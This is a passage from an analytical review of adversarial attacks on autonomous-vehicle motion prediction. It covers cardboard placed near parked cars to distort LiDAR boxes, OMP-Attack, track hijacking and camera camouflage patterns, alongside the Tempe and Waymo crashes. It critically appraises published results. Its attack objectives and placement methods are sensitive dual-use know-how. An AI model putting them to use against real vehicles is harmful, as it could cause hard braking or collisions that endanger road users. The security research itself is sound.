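In the example, a 1 metre error in the newest box moves the forecast by 1.7 metres, while the same error one frame earlier moves it by 0.7 metres. Learned predictors are far more complicated, but Lou and colleagues found a similar pattern in two of them. They perturbed one of the five input states at a time, added random noise to the other four, and searched for the perturbation that brought the parked car's forecast closest to the victim vehicle's plan.

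Without an attack, the average distance between forecast and plan was 6.3 metres for both predictors. Perturbing the newest state cut it to 2.7 metres for Trajectron++ and 3.9 metres for AgentFormer. The full series for AgentFormer shows how quickly the influence of older states falls:

| State perturbed | Average distance to the plan (AgentFormer) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 m |
| Two seconds old | 5.9 m |
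| 1.5 seconds old | 5.8 m |
| One second old | 5.8 m |
| Half a second old | 5.0 m |
| Newest | 3.9 m |

Lou and colleagues attribute the result to the design of each predictor. Trajectron++ reads the states in order with an LSTM, a neural network that updates a summary of past inputs at each step. The newest state is the last to change the summary before the forecast begins, and the network relies on it heavily. An error in an older state passes through several more updates and can fade, much as an old box error does in the example filter.

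An error in the current position affects AgentFormer more than an error in an older one because AgentFormer first converts the five states into a local coordinate system centred on the current frame. The order of reading can't be the reason, since AgentFormer is a transformer and can compare all five states at once. An error of 1 metre in an older position misplaces only that point, but the same error in the current position misplaces the origin, so all the older positions appear to be shifted by 1 metre in the opposite direction. The parked car then seems to have stood still and suddenly jumped.

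This finding is why Lou and colleagues chose a fixed attack point. However, the experiment altered the predictor's input directly, whereas in a real system an error has to pass through the tracker first. A filter like the one above would turn a 1 metre box error into a 0.5 metre position error plus a false speed, and would carry part of that error into the next states. The advantage of attacking the newest state may therefore be smaller with a tracker that smooths heavily. The experiment also covers only two predictors with a short, sparse history, and it isn't clear that a predictor with many more past frames would depend on the newest one as much.

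### Following an error through the whole system

A numerical example is manageable for one object and one filter, but a complete driving system has too many modules for that. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced the System Error Propagation Graph, a qualitative map of how an attack might spread from a sensor to the road. It has three kinds of node:

- **attacks**, such as false laser returns or a printed patch;
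- **errors** inside the software, such as a displaced box or a false track;
- **impacts** on the road, such as hard braking or a collision.

Arrows connect the nodes, and an error can spread along an arrow only if that arrow's condition holds. An arrow may start from several nodes. For example, an object might disappear from the combined camera and LiDAR output only if both sensors miss it.

The conditions refer to six attributes of a node. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably the error recurs from frame to frame, and intensity is how far it exceeds normal faults. The other three are whether the victim vehicle is moving, whether the error changes over time, and how far from the vehicle the error appears. An error keeps its attributes as it moves along the graph unless a rule changes them. For instance, if an attack works in fewer than 90% of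 frames, the error's continuity can be no higher than medium.

The rules for tracking and prediction are the most relevant here:

| Step | Condition | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detection error to tracking error | At least medium continuity, and an error that changes over time | Continuity rises from medium to high |
| Tracking error to forecast error | High continuity, and an error that changes over time | The error moves from medium distance to close |
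| Planning error to braking or collision | A close error and a moving victim vehicle | A physical consequence |

The worked example fits the condition that an error changes over time, since a constant offset ended up as a harmless parked car. It also fits the rule that tracking raises continuity. A tracker can make a false track persist by bridging the gaps in a flickering detection, and still weaken each false movement within it, as the filter did when it made a brief error fade.

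The researchers illustrate the graph with a ghost vehicle that an attacker creates by sending false laser returns to the LiDAR. The attacker can make the victim vehicle brake by placing the ghost directly in front of it. This is hard to do against modern sensors, particularly within 5 metres, because a real car at that distance returns a dense cloud of points. Alternatively, the attacker can create a moving ghost further away, so that the predictor forecasts it will come closer.

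Suppose the ghost is 25 metres ahead and 6 metres to the side. A car travelling at 8 metres per second has no immediate reason to brake for it. But if the ghost's track shows it moving sideways towards the lane at 2 metres per second, the predictor will forecast that it reaches the lane in three seconds, about when the car gets there. The attacker can therefore create a near conflict without faking anything at close range. Zhang and colleagues consider this the more feasible of the two, although it requires a steady sequence of false returns, and the LiDAR error must also prevail when the software combines the sensor data.

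This conclusion rests on analysis, and the complete chain was not tested. The graph can show where an attack is likely to fail, but not how often. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Later, 15 specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated each aspect of correctness as correct or largely correct. Among the measures of how much the graphs could express, the treatment of uncertainty scored lowest, with 53% approval.

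The rule that a forecast error needs high continuity also appears to conflict with the experiment by Lou and colleagues, in which one false state was enough. Both can be true, because one false state can make a single forecast wrong, while braking may require several false forecasts in a row, as with direct attacks. Which matters more depends on how quickly the planner reacts, and neither work settles that.

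Real systems can also block an error that gets through a research pipeline. Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo smooths an object's path before prediction and may make no forecast if the object is moving too slowly. It also uses its neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise relies mainly on the lanes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Apollo would make no forecast for the parked car in the attack by Lou and colleagues.

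Apollo's speed check is a serious reason to doubt that the attack works in general. It may not stop every attack on a parked car, though, because the speed it checks is itself an estimate from perception. If the false boxes produce a high enough speed, the car will no longer count as stationary. The protection depends on the check's threshold and on the smoothing applied before it. A higher threshold would block more false movements, but it would also delay the forecast for a parked car that really starts to pull out.

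### The measured effect of identity switches

An identity switch, like the one between the parked van and the passing car, can produce a much larger false movement than a displaced box. Trabelsi, Beveridge and Blanchard (2021), in *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how such switches affect forecasts. Their predictors are now old, but the experiment is useful because it compares predictors that depend on tracks with one that doesn't.

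One study trained three networks on a large driving dataset from Palo Alto to forecast five seconds of motion from one second of history. The first, which was track-free, received images showing where all objects had been, without information about which past position belonged to which object. The second received this information as arrows linking each object's past positions to its present one. The third, a hybrid, combined the track-free images with an LSTM that processed each object's history.

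| Network | ADE, perfect tracks | ADE, real tracker | FDE, perfect tracks | FDE, real tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track-free | 1.38 m | 1.38 m | 2.58 m | 2.58 m |
| Track-based | 1.33 m | 1.48 m | 2.56 m | 3.01 m |
| Hybrid | 1.35 m | 1.49 m | 2.55 m | 2.99 m |

Perfect tracks reduced the average error by only 2.5–4%, and a real tracker more than cancelled this gain, even though it had won the nuScenes tracking challenge. With that tracker, the final error of the two networks that used tracks rose by 17–18%. Not all of this increase comes from identity switches, because a real tracker makes other mistakes too.

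To isolate the effect of identity switches, Trabelsi and colleagues added them at random to perfect tracks, with a probability between 0% and 20% per track. The two networks that used tracks became less accurate than the track-free one at a probability of about 0.8%, and their errors rose steeply above 2%. Longer switches caused larger errors. At a probability of 1%, a switch lasting one time step raised the hybrid network's average displacement error (ADE) from 1.35 to 1.49 metres. Performance reportedly worsened by 35.5% when the switch lasted two steps and by 59.1% when it lasted until the end of the scene.

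The size of these effects is a little surprising. If only one track in a hundred contains a switch, an average increase of 0.14 metres means the error on each affected track rose by about 14 metres. Confusing a parked van with a car 2 metres away is unlikely to add that much error. The random switches may have exchanged vehicles that were far apart, which a real tracker would rarely do, so the exact thresholds are probably a poor guide to attacks. The results with the real tracker are more informative, and they also show that a predictor can do worse with an unreliable history than with none.

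The track-free network, however, lost more accuracy than the others on faster objects in dense traffic when the tracks were perfect. With the real tracker, it was still the most accurate of the three on these objects, with an ADE of 2.06 metres against 2.18 for the track-based network. Such a predictor would resist identity switches, but displaced boxes would still appear in its input images.

### Accidents involving wrong forecasts

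Two incidents on public roads in Arizona involved wrong forecasts of another road user's movement, although nobody had attacked either car. The first was the fatal crash in Tempe on 18 March 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the NTSB, the US federal accident investigator, describes how an Uber test vehicle struck a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

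Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's automated driving system repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. The NTSB linked these changes directly to the forecast, writing that "the system was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash*, 2019). According to *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the report, the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reset its tracking with each new classification. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, likewise describes a system that recomputed her trajectory from zero each time.

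In the worked example, each reset would return the estimated speed to zero, so a straight-line forecast would leave the pedestrian where she was. The system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports, and by then it was too late to brake safely.

This resembles the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues changed a car's label and its track disappeared. It is the reverse of the parked-car attack, because the software lost a real movement rather than adding a false one. The lost history was one of several causes. The system's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and police determined that the safety driver had been watching a television programme.

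In the second incident, in Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo (2024) attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led its software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. The company began installing a fix on 20 December and recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 (Shepardson, 2024).

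Waymo's defect description in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, confirms that the forecast was wrong. The fault could occur when a towed vehicle stayed at an angle to the towing vehicle instead of following directly behind it.

This case resembles an indirect attack less than Tempe does. The pickup really was at that angle and moving that way, and neither Waymo nor the recall report attributes the collisions to a false bounding box. This case seems closer to a direct attack, because the pickup's motion history was unusual but true. The second collision shows that cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation, so an attacker who found a reliable way to cause such a mistake might not need to develop a new attack for each car.

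Neither case is evidence that anyone has used such an attack on a public road. Zhang and colleagues surveyed research papers, not police or company records, so their survey doesn't establish whether it has happened. An attack might also be hard to recognise afterwards. If a car brakes for a parked vehicle that never moved, it looks much like an ordinary false alarm, and investigators would need the recorded sensor data, and probably roadside evidence, to tell the difference.

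## Attacks that place objects in view of the LiDAR

An attacker can falsify a parked car's state history by placing a few ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard, near it. The objects reflect laser light, which adds points that change the car's outline in the point cloud, so the detector's bounding box for the car is slightly wrong. Two published attacks use this error to mislead the predictor. Many of the examples so far come from the earlier attack, by Lou and colleagues. The later one, OMP-Attack, modifies the earlier attack to make the false forecast last longer.

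### How extra points move a box

A LiDAR records only the surfaces that face it. When the victim vehicle approaches a parked car from behind, its LiDAR records the rear and one side, and the detector has to infer the rest of the box. PIXOR, the detector that Lou and colleagues used, turns the point cloud into a grid seen from above and estimates boxes from what the cells contain. If an object adds a few points half a metre outside the car's side, the pattern still looks like a car, so the detector still reports one, but it may place the side further out and shift the whole box towards the lane.

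Earlier attacks on LiDAR detectors mostly targeted the confidence score, lowering it until the detector missed a real car or raising it until the detector reported a car that did not exist. An attack on the forecast needs the detector to keep reporting a bounding box for the car, because the tracker cannot build a false history of the car's positions without one.

To measure how far objects can move a box, the researchers tried 500 candidate locations in each of 100 nuScenes scenes and in one scene they recorded themselves. They compared the boxes with and without the objects over five consecutive frames. The 1-metre figure for most position errors comes from this experiment. The heading errors clustered around 1 and 3 radians, or about 57 and 172 degrees. At 172 degrees the detector has almost swapped the car's front and rear, an understandable mistake because the two ends look alike in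 a sparse set of points. The researchers describe errors of 1 radian as close to the true heading, which seems generous because such an error could make a car parked along the kerb appear to point across the next lane.

Newer detectors' heading estimates are also vulnerable to attack. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attacked four detectors by digitally altering point clouds. For objects the detectors still identified correctly, estimated heading was much more sensitive to the attacks than estimated position or size.

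### Why the search runs backwards

The attacker wants placements L that bring the forecast for the parked car as close as possible to the victim vehicle's plan. In the notation used earlier, with v for the victim vehicle's speed, the objective is:

```
choose L to maximise   average over v of  interference( Y(v), P(v) )

Y(v) = predict( track( detect( scans at speed v, objects at L ) ) )
P(v) = the original plan at speed v
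interference = 1 / ATD
```

The obvious method is to try many placements, run the whole pipeline on each, and keep the best. Lou and colleagues call this brute-force sampling and use it as their baseline. It is slow because the pipeline provides no gradient to guide the search and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 500 candidate positions, three objects can be arranged in more than 20 million ways, and each arrangement would need testing at several speeds. The chosen placement can also fail when the car's speed changes. In the early trial with the test car, the cardboard positions that made the planner brake at one speed were harmless when the car approached faster.

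Their own method works backwards from the forecast in two stages. The first ignores the objects and searches for a false state of the parked car that would bring its forecast path onto the planned path. The second searches for object placements that produce this state. The first stage needs only the predictor, which does provide gradients, and it finds only three numbers, the shifts in the parked car's two coordinates and in its heading. It changes only the newest state because the predictors are most sensitive to it.

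This choice also makes speed less of a problem. In a static scene, the scan from the fixed attack point is the same at any speed, so only the older states vary with speed.

PGD on the predictor alone could easily settle on a state that no object can produce. The loss therefore has two parts:

```
loss = distance( Y(v), P(v) )
     + distance from the state change to the nearest sampled box error
```

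The second part pulls the solution towards errors that the detector has made. The method groups the sampled errors by heading, starts a separate search in each group, and keeps each search within two standard deviations of its group's mean. Starting from several groups gives more varied solutions, so at least one is more likely to match a real placement. Finally, the method keeps only the state changes for which the outlines of the two vehicles overlap at some point in the forecast.

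### Averaging over speeds

The averaging in the objective comes from expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Attackers could already alter an image so that a classifier mislabelled it, but the effect often vanished when the camera moved or the light changed. The new technique included those changes in the search:

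```
ordinary attack:   maximise   log P(target class | x′)

expectation over   maximise   average over t of log P(target class | t(x′))
transformation:               − λ × average over t of distance( t(x′), t(x) )
```

Here x is the original, x′ is the altered version, and t is a random transformation such as a rotation, a change of lighting or the rendering of a 3D object from a new angle. The weight λ controls how strongly the search penalises visible changes. At each step, the method samples transformations and follows the average gradient. The altered object may be less effective in any single view, but it works in most views.

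The best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. It labelled an altered baseball an "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

Lou and colleagues replace the camera angles with speeds. For each sampled speed, a motion model calculates the victim vehicle's positions in the earlier frames. The method draws the parked car's older states at random from the sampled box errors, and PGD then uses the gradient of the average loss. Suppose one state change brings the forecast within 2 metres of the plan at 20 kilometres per hour, but leaves it 8 metres away at 10 and 30. Another leaves it 4 metres away at all three speeds. An attacker who planned only for 20 would choose the first, but averaging over the three speeds leads to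 the second, because its mean distance is 4 metres instead of 6.

The technique only prepares an attack for the variations that the attacker includes. The attack on the parked car, for example, averages over speeds but not over the victim vehicle's position in its lane. Athalye and colleagues also note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, which is a problem for an attacker who relies on objects near a car and can't simply make the box errors larger.

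### From a false state to a placement

The second stage matches useful state changes to box errors that the researchers have already sampled, each stored with the placement that caused it. For every pair of state change and error, it computes a weighted sum of the differences in the two coordinates and the heading. The Hungarian algorithm, which trackers often use for pairing, then finds the best overall matches. Finally, the method tries small adjustments around each matched placement and keeps the one that brings the box error closest to the wanted state change.

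This comparison treats the error in the box as the error in the state, which is reasonable only if the tracker does little smoothing.

The match will also rarely be exact, and the researchers do not report how much of the intended effect is lost. The loss can be large in a related attack on data that cars share with each other. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports a median forecast error of about 9 metres for the ideal false history but about 3 metres for the one the attack achieved.

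### Results on recorded scenes

The main experiments used 100 nuScenes scenes in which the recording car approached a vehicle parked at the roadside. The car started at least 20 metres from the vehicle and was less than 10 metres from it at the attack point. Lou and colleagues planned each attack on the annotated frames, then tested it on the denser 20-frames-per-second recording, choosing frames to imitate a car driving at 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 or 1.5 times the recorded speed. The software consisted of PIXOR, the CenterPoint tracker, Trajectron++ and a planner based on model predictive control. The attack changed the forecast with 12 extra LiDAR points, four from each of three simulated objects.

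The outcome depended on the number of queries, or placements the attacker could try on the victim vehicle's software. With 2,000 queries, the two-stage attack reached a CR of 63%, an ATD of 4.7 metres and a PRE of 2.2 metres. Its CR with 400 queries was already higher than that of brute-force sampling with 2,000, so working backwards needed about four-fifths fewer queries.

The researchers also sorted 400 plans, from 100 scenes at four speeds, by how the attack changed them. With 100 queries, more than half of the plans contained a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. The CR at 100 queries seems to have been about 40%, so the planner must also have reacted in some cases where the forecast and the plan did not cross. A planner that keeps a safety margin would do that. CR may therefore understate how often the attack changes the victim vehicle's behaviour.

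To test transfer, the researchers planned the placements with Trajectron++ and ran them on a system that used AgentFormer. The highest CR was 31%, with 500 queries. The researchers call this a black-box test, but only the predictor was unknown to the attacker. The placements depend on the errors of one detector, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would work on another.

The simulated objects were also less constrained than real ones, since the search placed them above the parked car, where a real object would need support. Adding points to a recorded scan is simpler than putting a solid object in the scene, because the object blocks some of the laser beams that would otherwise hit the car.

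### The test car

The road tests removed this doubt about simulated points. The researchers put two real pieces of cardboard near a parked Tesla Model 3 and drove past in a car with a 32-beam LiDAR. They had planned the placements from data recorded at 5 kilometres per hour. They counted an attack as successful if PRE was above 1 metre.

| Placement | Parked car on | 5 km/h | 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
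| Two-stage attack | Left | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Two-stage attack | Right | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brute-force sampling | Left | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The two-stage attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while random placements failed in all ten, five on each side. This is good evidence that the position of the cardboard matters. The advantage over brute-force sampling is less certain. On the left, the two-stage attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and brute-force sampling in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the two-stage attack's overall success rate runs from about 70% to 97%, but it applies only to repeated passes of the same two scenes with the same parked car. The rate might be very different on another street.

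Lou and colleagues recorded LiDAR and position data while driving past the objects and fed the data to the driving software afterwards. The "emergency brake" in their results is a path that the planner produced from this recording; the test car itself did not brake for the phantom movement. In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe this work as the first physical-world demonstration, with hard braking among its effects. This is accurate for the LiDAR scans, but nobody has yet shown a car braking on the road because of this attack. In a closed-loop test, the car might slow down at the first false forecast and then recover, or the braking might change what it records next and prolong the error.

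The researchers also tested small departures from the plan, all at 5 kilometres per hour with the parked car on the left:

| Change | Successes |
|---|---|
| Cardboard rotated by up to 30 degrees | 5 of 5 |
| Cardboard moved by 0.1 m | 3 of 5 |
| Cardboard moved by 0.3 m | 1 of 5 |
| Victim vehicle 1 m further left | 2 of 5 |
| Victim vehicle 1 m further right | 3 of 5 |

Five trials per row can show only a rough pattern, but the pattern makes sense. The detector's grid cells are about 0.1 metres wide, so a larger shift puts the extra points into different cells and can produce a different box. The weaker results with the car 1 metre to the side are also to be expected, because the method averages over speeds but not over lane position. Human and automated drivers both drift within a lane, although 1 metre is a lot.

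### Spoiling several forecasts in a row

In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) address the short duration of the first attack. A filter might remove a single odd state, and a planner that updates several times a second may ignore it. Their optimisation-driven multi-frame perturbation attack (OMP-Attack) searches for a sequence of five false states.

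It does this by repeating the single-state search. It first finds a false newest state for the history that ends at the attack point. It then steps back one frame, treats that frame as the present, and searches again:

```
history ending at t      →  false state for t
history ending at t − 1  →  false state for t − 1
…
history ending at t − 4  →  false state for t − 4
```

Each search changes only one state, so the gradients of different frames do not interfere with one another. But the histories overlap, so the false state for t − 1 is also the second-newest state in the history that ends at t, and the search for t does not account for it. This is probably tolerable because the predictors rely heavily on the newest state.

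The attacker then needs placements that produce the whole sequence as the victim vehicle approaches. Yu and colleagues score each candidate by how closely its box errors match the wanted sequence in position, heading and overall shape. The shape comparison tolerates small differences in timing. They search for the best score using particle swarm optimisation, which the black-box version of the direct attack also uses. The search treats each object as a single point. A real object only has to cover that point, so its exact size and angle should matter less.

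The comparison used 50 nuScenes scenes and the same driving models as the earlier work, and both attacks had 1,000 queries. At the attack point, OMP-Attack reached a CR of 64%, the single-state attack 42% and brute-force sampling 27%. PRE was 1.2 metres for the single-state attack and 2.4 metres for OMP-Attack. Neither new element raised the CR by itself. The single-state attack with particle swarm optimisation reached only 24%, and the five-state target with the old matching method reached 34%.

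The researchers also measured CR at the three steps before the attack point:

| Time step | Single-state attack | OMP-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps before | 26% | 38% |
| Two steps before | 10% | 58% |
| One step before | 24% | 52% |
| Attack point | 42% | 64% |
| Average | 26% | 53% |

OMP-Attack clearly lasts longer by this measure. But the effect on the planner depends on how often the false forecasts occur in a row within the same scene, which the averages don't show. The share of scenes with a phantom collision at all four steps cannot exceed 38%, the lowest figure in the column, and could be much smaller. If the steps were independent, it would be about 7%.

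All four steps are also at or before the attack point, and the first attack fades after that point. OMP-Attack makes the false forecasts start earlier, which gives the planner more chances to react. Whether the false forecasts continue after the victim vehicle passes the attack point is untested.

### How much better is OMP-Attack?

With only 50 scenes, the 95% interval is about 50% to 76% for a CR of 64%, and about 29% to 56% for a CR of 42%. The intervals overlap a little, but the gap of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

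The choice of settings is a more serious concern. As Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidate solutions in the swarm from 5 to 20, CR rose from 50% to 64%, fell to 44%, and then rose to 68%. A larger swarm should not make the attack worse, so the dip suggests that chance alone can change CR by 10 points or more. The paper's main result uses the setting that gave 64%.

The supplement to the paper contains an even more telling comparison. The researchers tested both attacks with simulated objects of five sizes. The headline result uses a diameter of 0.2 metres, which gives the largest gap of the five:

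| Diameter | CR, single-state | CR, OMP-Attack | PRE, single-state | PRE, OMP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 50% | 40% | 1.7 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.2 m | 42% | 64% | 1.2 m | 2.4 m |
| 0.3 m | 48% | 52% | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 0.4 m | 60% | 70% | 1.3 m | 3.2 m |
| 0.5 m | 56% | 66% | 1.5 m | 3.3 m |

OMP-Attack's advantage in CR shrinks from 22 points to 7 when averaged over the five sizes, and the older attack does better with the smallest objects. In PRE, the difference is more consistent, as OMP-Attack changes the plan about twice as much as the older attack at every size. PRE is therefore the better evidence that OMP-Attack is stronger, and it is also more relevant to driving on the road.

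Even that advantage shrinks when the predictor is unknown. When placements were planned on Trajectron++ and tested on AgentFormer, OMP-Attack had a CR of 26% and the single-state attack had 28%, a difference of one scene in 50. PRE was 1.7 metres for OMP-Attack and 1.4 for the single-state attack. As in the earlier work, the test changed only the predictor. Better optimisation against a known model does not seem to help much against an unfamiliar one, and an attacker would usually face an unfamiliar one.

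The experiments are also the nearest thing to a replication of the first attack. The 42% is well below the 63% that Lou and colleagues reported, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the later team allowed half as many queries and chose scenes in which the victim vehicle was still 10–15 metres behind the parked car at the attack point. Without an attack, the average distance between forecast and plan was 8.9 metres in these scenes and 6.3 metres in the original scenes, so the false forecast had further to move. The later team also stood to benefit from a weak baseline. Still, the rerun confirms that the effect exists outside the original group's experiments.

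### Missing the planned point

A car will rarely produce a scan from exactly the place the attacker planned for. Yu and colleagues therefore moved the victim vehicle up to 1 metre away from the attack point, forwards, backwards and to either side, and averaged the results:

| Distance from the attack point | CR, single-state | CR, OMP-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 42% | 64% |
| 0.1 m | 48% | 72% |
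| 0.2 m | 32% | 64% |
| 0.4 m | 20% | 66% |
| 0.6 m | 18% | 50% |
| 1 m | 12% | 62% |

This is the strongest result in favour of the newer method. Its CR shows no clear decline over the full metre of offset, while the CR of the single-state attack falls by more than half within 0.4 metres. The paper's claim that an offset of 0.1 metres already makes the single-state attack ineffective is too strong. It is based on a 3-metre rise in ATD, but CR did not fall at that offset.

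The table also suggests that the single-state attack could be less effective at speeds higher than those in the road tests. The test car's LiDAR completed ten scans per second. At 5 kilometres per hour, the car moves 14 centimetres between scans, so one scan always falls within 7 centimetres of the attack point. At 50 kilometres per hour, it moves 1.4 metres between scans, and the nearest scan can be 70 centimetres away. At that distance, the attack's CR is below 20% in the table. The nuScenes experiments include normal urban speeds but avoid this problem, because each attack point is a place where the dataset has a scan.

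Speed also affects how far the car travels during the two seconds that the five states cover. It travels less than 6 metres at 10 kilometres per hour but 28 metres at 50. At the higher speed, the oldest scans show the parked car from much further away, with far fewer points on both the car and the cardboard. This would seem to weaken an attack that needs several false states in a row more than one that needs only the newest. OMP-Attack may therefore be less affected by a missed attack point but more affected by high speed, though its evaluation kept the recorded speeds and did not include a real car.

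### Newer detectors

Both attacks depend on the errors of PIXOR, which dates from 2018, and no published test seems to have repeated either of them on a recent detector. The closest evidence comes from Chandorkar and colleagues, who compared two older detectors with two newer ones. One of their attacks added points to the scan, which is roughly what cardboard does. On nuScenes, it reduced average precision for cars, a standard score for detection accuracy, by these proportions:

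| Detector | Divides space into | Loss of average precision |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | Vertical columns | 85% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | Vertical columns | 32% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | Small 3D cells | 8% |
| CenterPoint (older) | Small 3D cells | 4% |

The design of the detector appears to matter more than its age. PIXOR's top-down grid is more like the columns than the 3D cells, so the two attacks may have been tested on a detector that is relatively easy to fool. The detectors with 3D cells were much more vulnerable when an attack shifted existing points, but an object at the roadside cannot do that.

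A detector may still be vulnerable to these attacks even if its average precision falls only slightly. The score mainly reflects whether the detector finds the car, and a box half a metre out of place can still count as a correct detection. That much drift over a few frames is enough for an attack on the forecast. As the finding about heading shows, a detector can also keep a high score while getting the heading badly wrong.

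White-box access seems to matter a great deal. The black-box attack in the same study typically reduced precision by less than 2.6% on every detector. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR models, includes a similar attack that uses only the detector's outputs and adds 20 points within half a metre of a car's bounding box. *ATLAS* (2026) covers a wider range of modern detectors, including some that combine several scans or add a camera, but it simulates laser spoofing instead of placed objects.

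None of these benchmarks runs a predictor on the detector's output. To find out whether the attacks work on current systems, researchers would need to place objects near a parked car, record scans at normal urban speeds, and measure how the boxes from several recent detectors move from frame to frame. Starting with the existing recordings of the cardboard would take little effort.

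## Attacks through cameras, trackers and shared perception data

A false state history can begin in a camera image, inside the tracker, or in data that another car sends, as well as in a LiDAR scan corrupted by cardboard near a parked car. In each case, the errors have to point in the same direction over several frames.

### Hijacking a track

Early attacks on camera perception tried to make the detector miss an object. Missing it in a few frames achieves little, since the tracker resumes the old track when the object reappears. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites Jia and colleagues (2020) as showing that such an attack must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to affect the tracker. It also reports that no attack on a detector had reached that rate.

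A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Suppose a tracker deletes a track only after 60 frames in a row without a match, and an attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame. An attack that hides the object in 90% of frames would then produce 60 misses in a row only 0.2% of the time. At 95% the chance is about 5%, and at 98% about 30%. Real detection failures tend to cluster, which would help the attacker, but the attack would still need a very high success rate per frame.

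Jia and colleagues attacked an object's track with a patch that makes the detector report the box shifted slightly against the object's real direction of motion. The tracker accepts these small shifts, and its filter turns them into a false velocity. After enough frames, the track has moved so far off that the object's true box no longer matches it. The tracker then starts a new track for the object, while the old one continues in the false direction until the tracker deletes it. A predictor would receive one track with false movement and another too short to be of much use.

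This was a digital demonstration with a single tracked object in view. Wang and colleagues note that a later work in progress questioned whether the patch was practical, because the patch must remove the true box and create a false one at the same time.

### A fixed pattern that seems to move

In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cover the body of the attacker's vehicle, except the windows, mirrors and tyres, with a computed pattern that stays fixed during the attack. The victim vehicle's cameras record the pattern from a slightly different angle in each frame, and the position error in the detector's bounding boxes grows a little each time. From these boxes, the tracker builds a history of a vehicle drifting into the victim vehicle's path.

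The pattern in this attack has to produce a different error from each viewing angle, and the errors have to form a sequence. Most earlier work treated a changing viewpoint as an obstacle. The altered turtle, for example, had to fool the classifier in the same way from every side.

The attack covers three consecutive frames. Let d(k) be the distance by which the pattern moves the centre of the detected box in frame k, measured along a chosen direction u. With s as the desired increase from one frame to the next, the main objective is:

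```
maximise   d(1) + d(2) + d(3)                                    move
           − λ × [ (d(2) − d(1) − s)² + (d(3) − d(2) − s)² ]     progress
```

The move term rewards any displacement in the right direction, and the progress term penalises displacement that does not grow steadily. Suppose s is 0.3 metres. Box errors of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 metres and errors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 metres both add up to 1.8 metres, so the move term rewards both equally. The progress term penalises only the constant errors, which produce no lasting false movement. Other terms keep the box's size, heading and confidence close to normal and restrict the pattern to smooth, printable colours.

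With one of the detectors, removing the progress term reduced the final displacement from 0.68 to 0.51 metres and the share of scenarios with hard braking from 57.5% to 26.7% in one of the two downstream pipelines. When the researchers kept the term but left out random variations in the vehicle's position and size during optimisation, the final displacement fell more, to 0.43 metres, but hard braking fell only to 46.7%. This is good evidence that steady growth in the error affects the planner more than the size of the last error.

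### How often the victim vehicle brakes

The experiments used 220 scenarios from nuScenes, with SUVs, sedans and vans ahead of the victim vehicle on either side, facing the same or the opposite way. The detectors were BEVDet, BEVDepth and FastBEV++, which all estimate 3D boxes from camera images. One downstream pipeline combined the AB3DMOT tracker with Trajectron++ and a planner based on model predictive control. The other combined CenterTrack, the HiVT predictor and a different type of planner. An attack succeeded if the planner braked at 3 metres per second squared or more within the three frames, which is firm braking but only about a third of a car's maximum on a dry road.

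| Test | Scenarios | Final displacement | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenarios, SUVs and sedans | 120 | 0.52 m | 55% and 62% |
| Same scenarios as in optimisation, ten other categories | 100 | 0.89 m | 76% |
| Best of those ten categories, vans | 8 | 0.93 m | 87.5% |

The first row gives one figure for each of the two pipelines. The 87.5% in Ju and colleagues' abstract is seven of eight scenarios, the same eight on which they optimised the pattern. Even as an estimate for that category, it has a 95% interval of about 53% to 98%. The figures of 55% and 62% are a fairer guide, because each pattern was tested on scenarios that had not been used to optimise it. The final displacement and its growth stabilised only when the researchers optimised the pattern on about 35 to 40 scenarios.

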